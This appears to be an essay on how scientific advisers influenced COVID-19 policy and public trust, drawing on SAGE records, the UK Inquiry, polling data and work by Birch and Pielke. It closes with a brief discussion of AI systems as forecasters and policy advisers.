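Boris Johnson heard from dissenters two weeks before the Declaration appeared. On 20 September 2020 he held a video call on "Should government intervene now and if so, how?", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023), which reproduces some of the meeting papers. Vallance, Whitty, Edmunds and McLean joined, as did three outsiders: Gupta, Carl Heneghan of Oxford, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist.

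In her briefing note, Gupta pointed out that society accepts some deaths from influenza without changing its way of life. She wrote that extraordinary measures would be justified "only if the risk of death" from COVID-19 was higher. Even then, a government could shield the vulnerable instead of restricting everyone. By September strong evidence showed that COVID-19 was several times deadlier, so her test left open whether extraordinary measures were justified. Her benchmark was also a value judgement. People may tolerate influenza deaths after weighing them carefully or because they no longer notice them.

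Tegnell supported acting against the virus, and he called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing. He favoured a mix of legal rules and voluntary measures, with few side effects, that people could keep up for a long time. He also admitted that the evidence for most measures was weak.

The next day, SAGE warned that infections might be doubling every seven days and that only a package of measures could reverse the rise (*SAGE 58 minutes*, 2020). Johnson rejected the circuit breaker SAGE wanted. The timing suggests that the dissenters influenced him, but the Treasury was also telling him that it opposed the measure. Heneghan, at least, had regular access. Hallett records that officials had invited him to discussions as early as April and that he was still talking to Johnson and his advisers on 1 November, the day after Johnson announced the second lockdown.

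American officials were more hostile. On 8 October 2020, four days after Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya signed their Declaration, Francis Collins emailed Fauci and a colleague about "three fringe epidemiologists" who had met the health secretary. He wrote that there "needs to be a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". Fauci replied with a critical article from Wired, and a week later told a television interviewer that the herd immunity idea was "nonsense and very dangerous". The American Institute for Economic Research obtained the emails under freedom of information law and published them in December 2021.

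Scientists often want colleagues to publish rebuttals of arguments they think are wrong. But Collins's request for an attack on the Declaration's premises was a problem because he ran the agency that funds most academic medical research in the US, so a scientist who heard him call a view "fringe" had a financial reason not to defend it. Collins also wanted the rebuttal to be devastating before anyone had worked out how effective shielding might be. A critic could have accepted that the harms of lockdown were serious and argued that focused protection would not avoid them.

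"Fringe" was also a doubtful description. Public health figures quoted in the British and American press almost all rejected natural herd immunity as a strategy, though this partly reflects whom journalists chose to call. In 2022 John Ioannidis, a critic of lockdowns, compared prominent signatories of the two statements and found highly cited scientists in both groups, but much larger Twitter followings among those who signed the memorandum. The blog Science-Based Medicine compared the Declaration to a tobacco company's boast in the 1940s that 113,597 doctors preferred its cigarettes. That is a fair criticism of citing the number of signatures, but it does not answer the argument about schools and cancer screening.

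Facebook also flagged a post about the Declaration as part of its work against misinformation. PolitiFact found that the post described the document accurately but left out how many scientists and officials had condemned it. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff later joined a lawsuit accusing the federal government of pressing platforms to suppress such views. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that officials were responsible for the restrictions on their posts or likely to cause new ones. The court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

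The dissenters met a prime minister and a US cabinet secretary within about two weeks, so they were not silenced. But many scientists without such connections saw how officials spoke about the dissenters.

### Macedo and Lee's case against the experts

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, turned these complaints into a general argument in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They aim it at the "laptop class", meaning people who could work from home, and especially at public health experts, academics and progressives. Their case runs roughly as follows:

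- Before 2020, most studies and many experts had doubted that closures and stay-at-home orders were worth their costs.
- In March 2020 democratic governments panicked and followed China's example, and experts dropped their doubts.
- Officials never settled whether they wanted to slow the virus or eliminate it, and they relied on models that counted deaths and left out everything else. Macedo and Lee call this "plainly irrational".
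- Experts and journalists then treated disagreement as misinformation, so nobody corrected the mistake.
- American states with stricter rules did not have lower death rates before vaccines arrived, and the costs fell most heavily on the poor, the young and essential workers.

Macedo and Lee give as an example of narrowed debate an article in an American Medical Association journal that called for action against doctors who spread misinformation. The article's examples of misinformation included claims that masks were of doubtful benefit, that recovery from infection contributes to population immunity, and that officials were contacting social media companies about posts. They argue that such claims were either correct or open to reasonable disagreement.

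The legal scholar Stephen Griffin, in *Macedo and Lee's "In Covid's Wake" (long post)* (2025) on the blog Balkinization, agrees with Macedo and Lee about overconfident experts but finds them much less convincing about the politicians who made the decisions. American courts uphold most laws if there is a rational basis for them, but laws that threaten fundamental rights face "strict scrutiny", which demands much stronger reasons. According to Griffin, Macedo and Lee apply strict scrutiny to lockdowns and the easier test to the recommendations of lockdown's critics. He argues that the main decisions would pass the easier test, because even Macedo and Lee concede there was some evidence for short closures.

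He is right that they need to state their standard. But Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant think a government must justify any restriction of basic liberties, which gives them a reason to hold it to a higher standard than its critics.

Griffin also doubts that ignoring costs was irrational, though he admits that this argument makes him uncomfortable. American governments did not systematically study the costs before going to war in Vietnam or Iraq, or before deregulating finance, and he thinks democracies in a crisis care more about whether a decision seems legitimate than about its costs. This explains how officials could leave out the costs, but those earlier decisions are not reassuring precedents.

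Parmet, a public health lawyer, has a personal stake in the dispute because she helped write an open letter of March 2020 that Macedo and Lee cite as evidence that experts changed their minds. She replies that the earlier warnings were about quarantines and travel bans, which governments had often used against immigrants and other unpopular groups, and that rules applying to everybody were a different matter. The letter also called on governments that imposed compulsory measures to protect people from losing their jobs and income.

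She also notices a tension in the book. Macedo and Lee tell experts to "stay in their lane", yet blame epidemiologists for not counting economic and social costs. An epidemiologist who reports only cases and deaths is staying in her lane, so someone else should have counted those costs.

Parmet's strongest reply is about who held power. The governors who made the decisions were mostly Republicans, and by the summer of 2020 most of them were closer to the Declaration's position than to its opponents'. Many states opened bars and restaurants before schools, against the advice of many public health experts, and Nevada limited churches more tightly than casinos. This is easier to explain if businesses also had influence than if a cautious professional class was in charge.

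Griffin and Parmet complain that the book says little about President Trump. Fauci worked for him, the federal government paid for much of what states did, and Trump's unpredictability may have affected the advice. Macedo and Lee answer that other democracies made similar mistakes under other leaders. The British record supports them, because ministers in London also lacked a serious estimate of what lockdown would cost.

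Experts discussed the losses from COVID-19 policies early on, so "ignored" is still too strong a word. Economists began publishing comparisons within weeks, and SAGE warned about the harm to pupils in the summer of 2020. Parmet says she took part in many academic discussions of these tradeoffs, which contradicts Macedo and Lee's claim that universities hardly held any. There is much better support for the narrower claim that official advice quantified infections but described most other losses only in words. The claim that leading officials tried to discredit an alternative is also much better supported, and Parmet herself finds that attempt troubling.

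### How far did trust fall?

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table gives the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

| Survey | Share | What had happened since the survey above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 76% | – |
| January 2019 | 86% | No pandemic yet |
| April 2020 | 87% | The first wave and the first closures |
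| November 2020 | 84% | Prolonged school closures and a presidential election |
| December 2021 | 77% | Vaccines, vaccine mandates and the Delta variant |
| October 2023 | 73% | Omicron and the end of almost all restrictions |
| October 2024 | 76% | Nothing comparable |

Pew's next survey, a year later, gave about the same result as the last row. Confidence fell by 14 percentage points between April 2020 and October 2023, then recovered slightly, but it has hardly changed since 2016. News reports usually measure from April 2020, when frightened people were looking to scientists for help, which makes the fall look as large as possible.

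Between April 2020 and October 2024, confidence in scientists fell from 85% to 66% among Republicans but only from 91% to 88% among Democrats. In October 2024, 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, and 48% wanted them to concentrate on establishing facts.

Trust in doctors seems to have fallen much further. Roy Perlis and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 rounds of an online survey of about 443,000 American adults. The share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Some of the contrast with Pew comes from the different questions. Someone who moved from "a lot" of trust to "some" counts as a loss here but might still tell Pew she had a fair amount of confidence. Trust declined in every social group examined. People with little trust most often complained that money came before patients or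 that care was poor, and fewer mentioned political or other outside agendas.

There is less sign of a collapse elsewhere. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's public distrusted them overall. The United States ranked 12th. A single survey can't show whether trust had fallen, but most publics still trusted scientists after nearly every government had imposed restrictions. Respondents rated scientists higher for competence than for listening, and only 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views.

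### Threats, new laws and new leaders

A minority of people went beyond distrust and threatened scientists and health officials. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19, and 15% said they had received death threats, though scientists with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Van-Tam told the UK Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. In 2022 an American court sentenced a man to 37 months in prison for emails threatening to kill Fauci and Collins. Bhattacharya has said he also received death threats.

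Less famous officials, who had no bodyguards, were also harassed. Julie Ward and colleagues reported in 2022 that 57% of the local American health departments they surveyed had experienced harassment in the first eleven months of the pandemic. They also identified 222 public health officials who had left their posts, and more than a third of them had been harassed.

The abuse made openness about scientific advice riskier. Whitty told the Inquiry that governments should normally publish the advice, but that naming the scientists could endanger them and their families and might put good people off advising.

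American state legislatures took powers away from health officials. Kaiser Health News counted 26 states that had passed such laws by September 2021, and the Washington Post counted at least 30 by March 2023, nearly all with Republican legislatures. Some laws moved decisions to elected politicians. In Pennsylvania, voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Montana gave local elected bodies more control over health officers' orders. Other laws banned particular measures in advance, such as North Dakota's law barring state officials from requiring masks.

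A rule like Pennsylvania's addresses a complaint of many critics of "follow the science" because it requires elected representatives to decide how long restrictions are worth keeping. A ban on mask orders, by contrast, settles the tradeoff before anyone knows how deadly the next virus will be or whom it will kill, which is as hard to defend as settling it from epidemiology alone.

The critics gained the most influence after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health, the job Collins had held when he wrote his email. Macedo and Lee had publicly urged Bhattacharya's appointment. Marty Makary, a surgeon who had criticised school closures and vaccine mandates, became head of the Food and Drug Administration. Kulldorff joined the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. By February 2026 Bhattacharya was also acting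 director of the CDC, and Parmet concluded that the Declaration's supporters had "prevailed".

With these appointments, Trump and the Senate gave people who had objected to the experts of 2020 responsibility for much of the government's expert advice. The appointments don't show that most Americans had come to agree with the Declaration, because voters chose Trump for many reasons, including prices and immigration.

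### Did the experts cause the loss of trust?

Macedo and Lee imply that experts lost the public's trust by pressing burdensome policies on weak evidence and stigmatizing people who disagreed. Trust was high before the restrictions and lower afterwards, which fits this explanation. But many other things happened in the same years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the experts' conduct caused the decline.

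The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the first lockdowns turned people against scientists. By November 2020 Americans had lived through most of the closures and pupils in many cities were still at home, yet confidence was only three points lower than in April. Half of the total fall came in the next thirteen months, when most states were lifting restrictions. People may have reacted late, for example when they saw their children's test results, but the figures would look much the same if something else in 2021 had caused the fall.

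Vaccine mandates are one possible cause of the backlash. In 2021 many employers and some states began to require vaccination, and the Biden administration tried to make large companies either require it or test their workers. In 2024 Stephen Rains and Adam Richards compared states that required vaccination with states that banned such requirements. They found no effect on COVID-19 vaccination, but fewer people in the states with mandates later got boosters or flu vaccines. Resentment of the mandates could explain this, but the states also differed in many other ways. The study also measured vaccinations, which are at best indirect evidence of trust in scientists.

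The split between parties suggests that political leaders played a large part in the backlash. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the share of Republicans who trusted Fauci to provide reliable information fell from 77% in April 2020 to 48% in September, while among Democrats it rose from 80% to 86%. Between those two polls, Trump began to criticise Fauci publicly. Both groups had heard the same advice from Fauci, so the advice alone cannot explain why their trust moved in opposite directions.

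Republicans might also have lost trust without Trump's prompting, because they tended to value liberty more and so had more to lose by following the advice. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat showed in 2012 that conservatives' confidence in science had been declining for decades. The surveys can't separate these explanations. Partisanship also doesn't explain the decline that Perlis and colleagues found among patients of every kind.

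At least part of the fall in trust in scientists probably had little to do with scientists, because Americans were losing confidence in institutions generally. In Gallup's annual survey, the average share of Americans with high confidence in institutions such as banks, churches and newspapers fell from 36% in 2020 to 27% in 2022.

Misinformation surely contributed, but researchers have better evidence of its effect on vaccination than on trust. Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people in Britain and the US to see either false or accurate posts about COVID-19 vaccines. False posts reduced the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points in each country. Because assignment was random, the experiment shows that the posts caused the change, at least briefly, but not how many such posts people saw in ordinary life.

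Outside the laboratory, one British study comes closer to isolating a cause. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven across England during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues were already surveying tens of thousands of people about their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic. Confidence fell sharply in England over the following days, but people in Scotland and Wales showed no comparable fall in confidence in their own governments. The scientists' advice had not changed that week, so people were evidently reacting to a powerful man who seemed to have broken the rules.

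Experts' inconsistency is another plausible cause of the backlash. Officials first discouraged masks, then recommended them. In June 2020 more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter that supported mass protests against racism but opposed protests against stay-at-home orders. They argued that racism was a threat to health. That judgement is defensible, but it ranked protesting racism above other reasons for gathering, and people who had been unable to hold a funeral could reasonably ask why their reason ranked lower. No survey shows how much the letter reduced trust in experts.

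### What experiments on trust found

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five experiments on more than 6,000 Americans to test how news about COVID-19 models affected trust, varying how the news described uncertainty and who criticised the models. Emphasizing uncertainty reduced trust in some of the experiments. Downplaying it raised support for science-based policy at first, but the gain shrank, and trust could fall, once participants learned that a projection had turned out wrong. Criticism from Democratic politicians reduced trust more than criticism from Republicans did, perhaps because people expected it less.

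An adviser who sounds certain may therefore gain support now but lose trust later. Other experiments suggest that advisers can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a range around a number reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the number might be wrong reduced it more. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) told Danes and Americans about a hypothetical vaccine. When the description disclosed drawbacks, fewer people wanted the vaccine, but trust in health authorities held up better. Vague reassurance lowered trust without increasing acceptance.

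Scientists seem to lose little credibility by recommending a policy, at least in mild forms. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a statement in which a fictional climate scientist either only reported a finding or also urged some kind of action. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Taking a side in an election is riskier. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020, and Floyd Zhang later surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom he first showed the endorsement. Trump supporters who saw it trusted Nature much less and asked for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines less often, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

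Participants in all these studies read a short text and answered questions minutes later, and none had lost a business or spent a year teaching a child at home. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to a year of "follow the science", but a survey that followed the same people from 2019 could come closer to an experiment than the national averages do. Researchers could compare Republicans in states with long school closures with Republicans in states with short ones, and do the same for Democrats. If trust fell equally in both kinds of state, the closures were probably not the main reason for the decline.

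## How can experts advise on a value-laden choice without making it?

An adviser who recommends a policy may keep the public's trust and still make a choice that belongs to someone else. In *Science and policy in extremis*, Birch (2021) examined SAGE's minutes and papers from early 2020 with this problem in mind.

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls advice normatively light if it endorses no particular course of action. Such advice takes the form "if you want this, that would be an effective way to get it", or "if you do this, we expect that to happen". Normatively heavy advice endorses a course of action and so, at least by implication, recommends against the others. Light advice still involves some value judgements, such as which options to mention, but it avoids most of those the decision depends on.

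Birch prefers light advice in normal times mainly to avoid what he calls an accountability gap. Suppose scientists recommend closing schools and a minister agrees. The scientists have judged that overwhelmed hospitals would be worse than months without school, but voters can't remove them. The minister, whom voters can remove, can only say that he trusted his advisers, so nobody has to defend the judgement itself.

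Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE "does not recommend policy", but Birch found exceptions from the start. In January another advisory group described screening travellers at ports as "not advised", and SAGE supported its position. On 5 March SAGE wrote that "the science supports" isolating cases and their households, and later isolating the most vulnerable. Birch places that phrase on the border between light advice, which reports the evidence, and heavy advice, which tells ministers what to do, because a minister could read it either way. On 16 March SAGE's modelling group gave heavy advice when it agreed that suppression "should be followed as soon as practical".

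### One recommendation, written both ways

In its 18 March advice, quoted by Birch, SAGE said only that the evidence "now supports" closing schools nationally to stop intensive care from running out of beds. A plainly heavy version would be "Close schools across the country this week."

A light version could have used the estimates SAGE had at the time. SAGE wrote nothing like the table below, and the confidence ratings are only illustrative.

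| Option | Effect on the epidemic | Effect on pupils in England | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | Each case infects about one other; London may run out of intensive care beds by early April | Most can still attend | Low |
| Close schools in London only | Cuts transmission there by perhaps 10–20%, with little effect elsewhere | Roughly one in six loses classroom teaching | Low |
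| Close schools nationally to most pupils | Cuts transmission by 10–20% everywhere, which may or may not make the epidemic shrink | Most of nearly nine million lose classroom teaching, and deprived pupils suffer most | Low, because nobody knows how readily children pass on the virus |

The scientists could have added: "If your priority is to protect intensive care, national closure gives you the best chance. If you would rather keep children in class, you will need to cut transmission by a similar amount in some other way."

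Most ministers would probably have closed the schools after reading either version, but with the light one they would have had to explain why hospital beds mattered more than lessons. They would also have seen from the last column what to find out before deciding how long to keep schools closed.

Advisers can give firm advice while being open about whose values it relies on. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that they identify social values as separate premises or as commissions from outside science. SAGE could have written advice as clear as an order while showing that the minister had supplied the goal: "You have told us that intensive care must not overflow. On that basis, close the schools."

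Experts can advise without making the choice only if ministers state a goal, and a vague goal is little help. Robert Hoyle, a scientist who advised the Welsh Government, told the Hallett inquiry that he asked about the strategy at his first meeting. The answer was essentially "to reduce harm or harms", and he was never convinced that it became any clearer.

### The honest broker

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, proposed a more active role for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A review in *American Scientist* (2008) retells his example of a visitor who asks where to eat. A pure scientist describes a healthy diet, and a science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose.

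An advocate reduces the number of choices, while an honest broker clarifies them or adds to them. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke says he thinks open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a contested subject, and he would give the job to a committee because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant.

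Pielke (2007) concludes in *Values* that science plays a different part when people share values and uncertainty is low, and he does not want a broker for every decision. When a tornado is approaching, people in a building share a goal and mainly need to know where it will strike. But no medical study will bring people to agree on whether to allow abortion. COVID-19 had features of both cases. In March 2020 nearly everyone wanted to keep hospitals from collapsing, though the forecasts were very uncertain. By the summer people were arguing about how much schooling to give up, which made the case for a broker much stronger.

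An adviser can also give light advice and still be a poor honest broker, for example by listing two policies and endorsing neither when there is a better third. Until mid-March 2020, SAGE assumed that restrictions would be one-off measures lasting about 13 to 17 weeks. Birch found no concrete evidence that it had seriously considered closing schools repeatedly until a vaccine arrived. Even a neutral list of options given to ministers on 10 March could therefore have omitted the strategy they adopted two weeks later.

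The American Scientist reviewer argues that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choices. In 1984 the Warnock committee in Britain proposed allowing research on human embryos only until 14 days after fertilisation. The reviewer credits that limit with calming a bitter conflict over values, and Parliament wrote it into law in 1990. The example shows that a recommendation can help people who disagree live with a decision, but not that the experts should have made the decision themselves.

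### When should an adviser just say "do it"?

Delay can be deadly in an epidemic. At the growth rate that Imperial's assumptions implied for March 2020, two extra days spent preparing a careful list of options would have left Britain with about 30% more infections. Birch therefore allows heavy advice in a grave emergency. He borrows from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that a leader may break ordinary moral rules to save a community from disaster. Birch thinks an adviser may similarly set aside the rule against heavy advice if three things are true:

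- the adviser justifiably concludes that one action is the best available way to prevent a terrible outcome;
- a neutral list of options would not reliably lead politicians to take that action;
- the outcome would be bad enough to outweigh the adviser's other duties, including the duty to help voters hold politicians to account.

He believes the advice of 16–18 March met all three conditions. Hundreds of thousands of lives were at risk, and politicians dislike sudden changes of course.

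The second condition is the hardest to accept, because advisers may be unable to tell why a politician is failing to act. If Johnson delayed because he didn't understand doubling times, a blunt instruction would have helped him do what he wanted. But if he understood the forecast and cared more about keeping businesses open, advisers giving the same instruction would have been pressing their own priorities on him.

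Advisers can also believe that they meet Birch's conditions while recommending the wrong strategy. SAGE's members may have done so on 5 March, when they thought milder measures would prevent a disastrous second wave in the autumn. Birch replies that their belief was not justified because they had considered too few options, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

Birch's best safeguard is to make advisers say under what circumstances they would regret their own recommendation. On 5 March, SAGE could have warned that if, for instance, a vaccine arrived, milder measures might lead to tens of thousands of deaths that stronger ones would have prevented. Advisers recommending school closures could say that children would suffer without any benefit if the virus had already spread widely without symptoms and most people were immune. Advisers would explain how likely each possibility was, and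 ministers could decide whether to take the risk.

### How a menu can bury a warning

On 21 September 2020, SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures from which to assemble a package: a circuit-breaker lockdown, working from home, a ban on visiting other households, online teaching at universities, and the closure of pubs, restaurants and similar businesses.

The government adopted only one of the five, the advice to work from home. It added weaker measures of its own, such as halving the limit on wedding guests from 30 to 15. Infections kept rising. Birch argues that SAGE should have told ministers to adopt the whole list at once, which would have forced them to accept the advice or openly reject it.

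He may be right, but light advice can still be precise, and a more precise menu could also have helped. SAGE could have stated which combinations would probably make infections fall and which would not. If infections were doubling every seven days, as SAGE feared, they would be 16 times as high after four weeks. A minister who chose only working from home would then have been choosing continued growth, and critics could have said so.

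Ministers also have to question the advice they get. Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency*, compares SAGE's first months with the intelligence and military advice before the Iraq War in 2003. He argues that in both cases ministers failed to challenge flawed advice because they welcomed it. He wants politicians to engage with experts early and ask about their assumptions, instead of keeping their distance.

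SAGE's work improved after the head of the government's COVID-19 Taskforce began attending its meetings in December 2020, because the scientists then had a better idea of what policies were conceivable. But closer contact with government can also distort the modelling. Birch describes a "reasonable worst case" that officials and modellers drew up in the summer of 2020 and agreed with ministers. It assumed that unspecified measures would stop infections from rising in mid-September, so the official worst case included a successful government response. Birch argues that politicians may tell modellers which measures they are willing to take, but not what effect those measures will have.

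A government could avoid confusion among ministers by giving experts more power to decide. Parliament could set a limit on hospital occupancy and let public health officials decide how to stay within it, much as parliaments set an inflation target and let a central bank choose the interest rate. That would save time, but officials could often meet the limit by closing either pubs or primary schools, and choosing between them is another value tradeoff.

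Sweden went furthest in leaving decisions to experts. Its ministers traditionally give public agencies a lot of independence, and in 2020 the government relied heavily on its Public Health Agency. The official commission that reviewed Sweden's response concluded in 2022 that this reliance had been too one-sided. Expert discretion needn't mean stricter rules, since the agency favoured lighter restrictions than most European governments imposed.

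### Putting other harms in front of ministers

On 23 April 2020, the day Sturgeon asked for a "grown up conversation", the Scottish Government published a framework that divided the epidemic's damage into four harms: direct harm to health from COVID-19, other harm to health such as missed treatment, harm to society including lost schooling and isolation, and harm to the economy. Ministers applying a four-harms test have to say something about schools and jobs, which England's five conditions for easing its first lockdown did not require.

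The framework doesn't include a way to compare the harms. In the example of an eight-week school closure, 4,000 life-years would appear under one heading and 8 million pupil-weeks under another, and ministers would still have to choose. They also need good evidence on each harm. Public Health Scotland regularly gave statistics to a group of officials working on the four harms, but Scotland's main scientific advisory group had no expert in health economics or ethics. Hallett thinks such experts would probably have helped.

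The Netherlands responded to the dominance of medical specialists by setting up a Social Impact Team in 2022 to advise on the social and economic effects of pandemic measures. The team started work after the lockdowns had ended. If it had existed in 2020, ministers could have compared a medical warning with an account of what a closure would do to pupils and small businesses.

British advice had a similar gap. *Bespoke science*, a study of COVID-19 advisory committees, reports that SAGE had no socioeconomic experts. It did have behavioural scientists, but their job was to help people follow measures medical experts recommended, not to ask whether those measures were worthwhile.

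When a government consults experts from several fields, someone needs to combine their work. Pielke (2023), in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, notes that Italy assembled advisers in public health, social science and ethics but did not turn their work into coherent advice. One alternative is to let the panels disagree in public. *On elephants and octopuses* discusses a proposal by the philosopher Stephen John in which several panels each make a recommendation that combines facts with values. A medical panel might recommend closing schools while a panel on childhood recommends closing restaurants. Ministers would have to choose between them, so they couldn't claim that they just followed the science.

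Ethics councils can explain what is at stake in a value-laden choice. In March 2020 the German Ethics Council insisted that elected politicians, not scientists, had to make the most painful decisions. British officials had begun to prepare for similar questions before the pandemic. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's paper *Moral and Ethical Advisory Group* (2019) is dated 27 November 2019, about a month before the first reports from Wuhan.

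General principles leave much of a value-laden choice unsettled. The Siracusa principles, an internationally recognised set of conditions for restricting human rights, allow only the least restrictive measure that will achieve its purpose. Rainey and colleagues ask for whom it must be least restrictive, since an order to stay at home is much harder on people with little private space.

New Zealand published ethical guidance for a pandemic, *Getting Through Together*, in 2007. In its first report, in November 2024, the country's Royal Commission on COVID-19 still had to urge future governments to look after all aspects of people's lives and to be open about tradeoffs. A list of values is most useful if officials must show how they applied it to a particular decision.

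### What the UK Inquiry asked for, and what the government accepted

SAGE eventually became more open about its advice, and Hallett's Recommendation 4 would extend that openness to other kinds of advice. In a national emergency, the UK's governments would routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice, and the minutes of expert groups, as early as possible. They could withhold material for good reasons such as personal safety, national security or legal privilege.

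The government published SAGE's shortlist on 12 October 2020, three weeks after ministers received it, and the Treasury briefing against a circuit breaker stayed private. If both had appeared in September, economists could have pointed out what the briefing left out while there was still time for a different decision.

The government replied in March 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) broadly agrees with the recommendations but commits to little on this one. It cites 2024 guidance under which SAGE's papers and minutes will appear "as and when appropriate", and says officials will try to publish them as soon as practicable. It makes no comparable promise about economic and social advice, the larger change Hallett wanted.

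It also reserves the decision for "the government of the day", which would assess the risks of publishing in light of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion. There is a case for some discretion, since early news of a mask shortage, for example, might lead people to hoard masks. But the inclusion of public opinion is worrying, because a government could use it to hide unpopular or embarrassing advice that it was ignoring. Pielke thinks the public should learn what advice leaders received and why they did or didn't follow it.

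Recommendation 7 would legally require officials in England to assess how their decisions affect children's rights. The government refused to legislate "at this time". It said a compulsory assessment could become "a mechanical recitation of points", and quoted Hallett's own remark that many decision-makers might have felt they had no time for formal assessments.

Both objections have some force. Officials could hardly have completed a serious assessment in the two days before schools closed in March 2020. Welsh ministers already had a legal duty to consider children's rights, yet Hallett criticised their government along with the other three. But the rule of six that autumn was less rushed, and officials could have used an assessment to weigh the value of a simple rule against what young children would lose by not playing together. In Recommendation 8, Hallett says that if officials can't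 carry out equality assessments during a crisis, they should resume them as soon as possible. The same rule could apply to children's rights assessments in urgent cases.

In Recommendation 15, Hallett says Parliament should normally vote on sweeping emergency powers before they take effect. If ministers have to act first, the rules should usually expire within two months. The government accepted the principle of parliamentary oversight but said future governments would choose the procedure case by case.

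In its pandemic strategy of March 2026, the health department promised to review the evidence on community measures and develop a set of policy options that takes account of their indirect harms. This less noticed commitment may do more to prevent rushed or incomplete lists of options, because officials could start an emergency with a draft that already included school closures and alternatives to them.

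The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks what the government does. Anyone can check whether the options exist, but it will be much harder to judge whether ministers have published advice "as and when appropriate".

### What has been tried so far

No country has yet tested these remedies in another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The evidence comes from the later stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, a smaller outbreak and an exercise.

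| Remedy | Objection it helps to answer | Trial so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare options in advance | Emergencies leave no time to write a menu | None; the UK promised a set of options in 2026 |
| State the effect of each option and the confidence in it | A menu can bury a warning | SAGE's shortlist of September 2020 shows what can happen without this |
| Use a central team to question scientists and brief ministers | Ministers may not understand the numbers | The COVID-19 Taskforce from 2020; a UK exercise in 2025 |
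| Consult social, economic and ethics panels | Whoever chooses the options makes a value judgement | Italy in 2020, without combining their work |
| Publish all the advice | Nobody answers for the values behind a decision | SAGE's minutes from May 2020, but not the economic advice |

Mpox, a smaller outbreak than COVID-19, spread to many countries in 2022. Hallett was concerned to learn that British modellers, clinicians and behavioural scientists were again "somewhat siloed" during the outbreak, although COVID-19 had already exposed the problem. If scientists in neighbouring fields had trouble working together, bringing in economists and ethicists during an emergency will probably be harder.

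In autumn 2025, Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic rehearsal, tested key elements of a central taskforce. The government plans to report the results in winter 2026. A rehearsal can show whether advice reaches the right people in time, but ministers don't have to close real schools or defend the decision to parents.

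## What does the case teach about AI advisers?

In March 2020, a minister who wanted to know what closing schools would do had to ask SAGE and wait. Today she could also ask an AI adviser, an AI system that people or governments consult about what they should do. Such a system may earn trust by predicting well, but people may then also trust it on what to value, even though accurate predictions are no evidence of good judgment about values.

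Two AI systems can make identical forecasts but give opposite recommendations because they value outcomes differently. In the example of the eight-week school closure, closing is right only if a life-year is worth more than 2,000 pupil-weeks. A system that values a life-year at 500 pupil-weeks would recommend keeping schools open, while one that values it at 5,000 would recommend closing them. Their forecasts would receive the same scores, so scoring the forecasts can't help anyone judge which system has the better values.

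### How well AI systems now forecast

AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting contests, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters, the people with the best records, on a regularly renewed set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

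Much of the advantage comes from speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster warns that these tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

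A government deciding whether to close schools has to forecast what will happen if it does and what will happen if it doesn't, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* dates the test to about a year ago and reports that experts now expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail the top superforecasters.

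Even a correct conditional forecast can make school closures look harmful, because cities tend to close schools when an outbreak is bad. Comparisons between countries sometimes made lockdowns look harmful in the same way. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because a city either closes its schools or keeps them open, and the forecast for the other choice can't be checked. An AI adviser therefore has less of a track record on the facts that matter for policy than its tournament results suggest.

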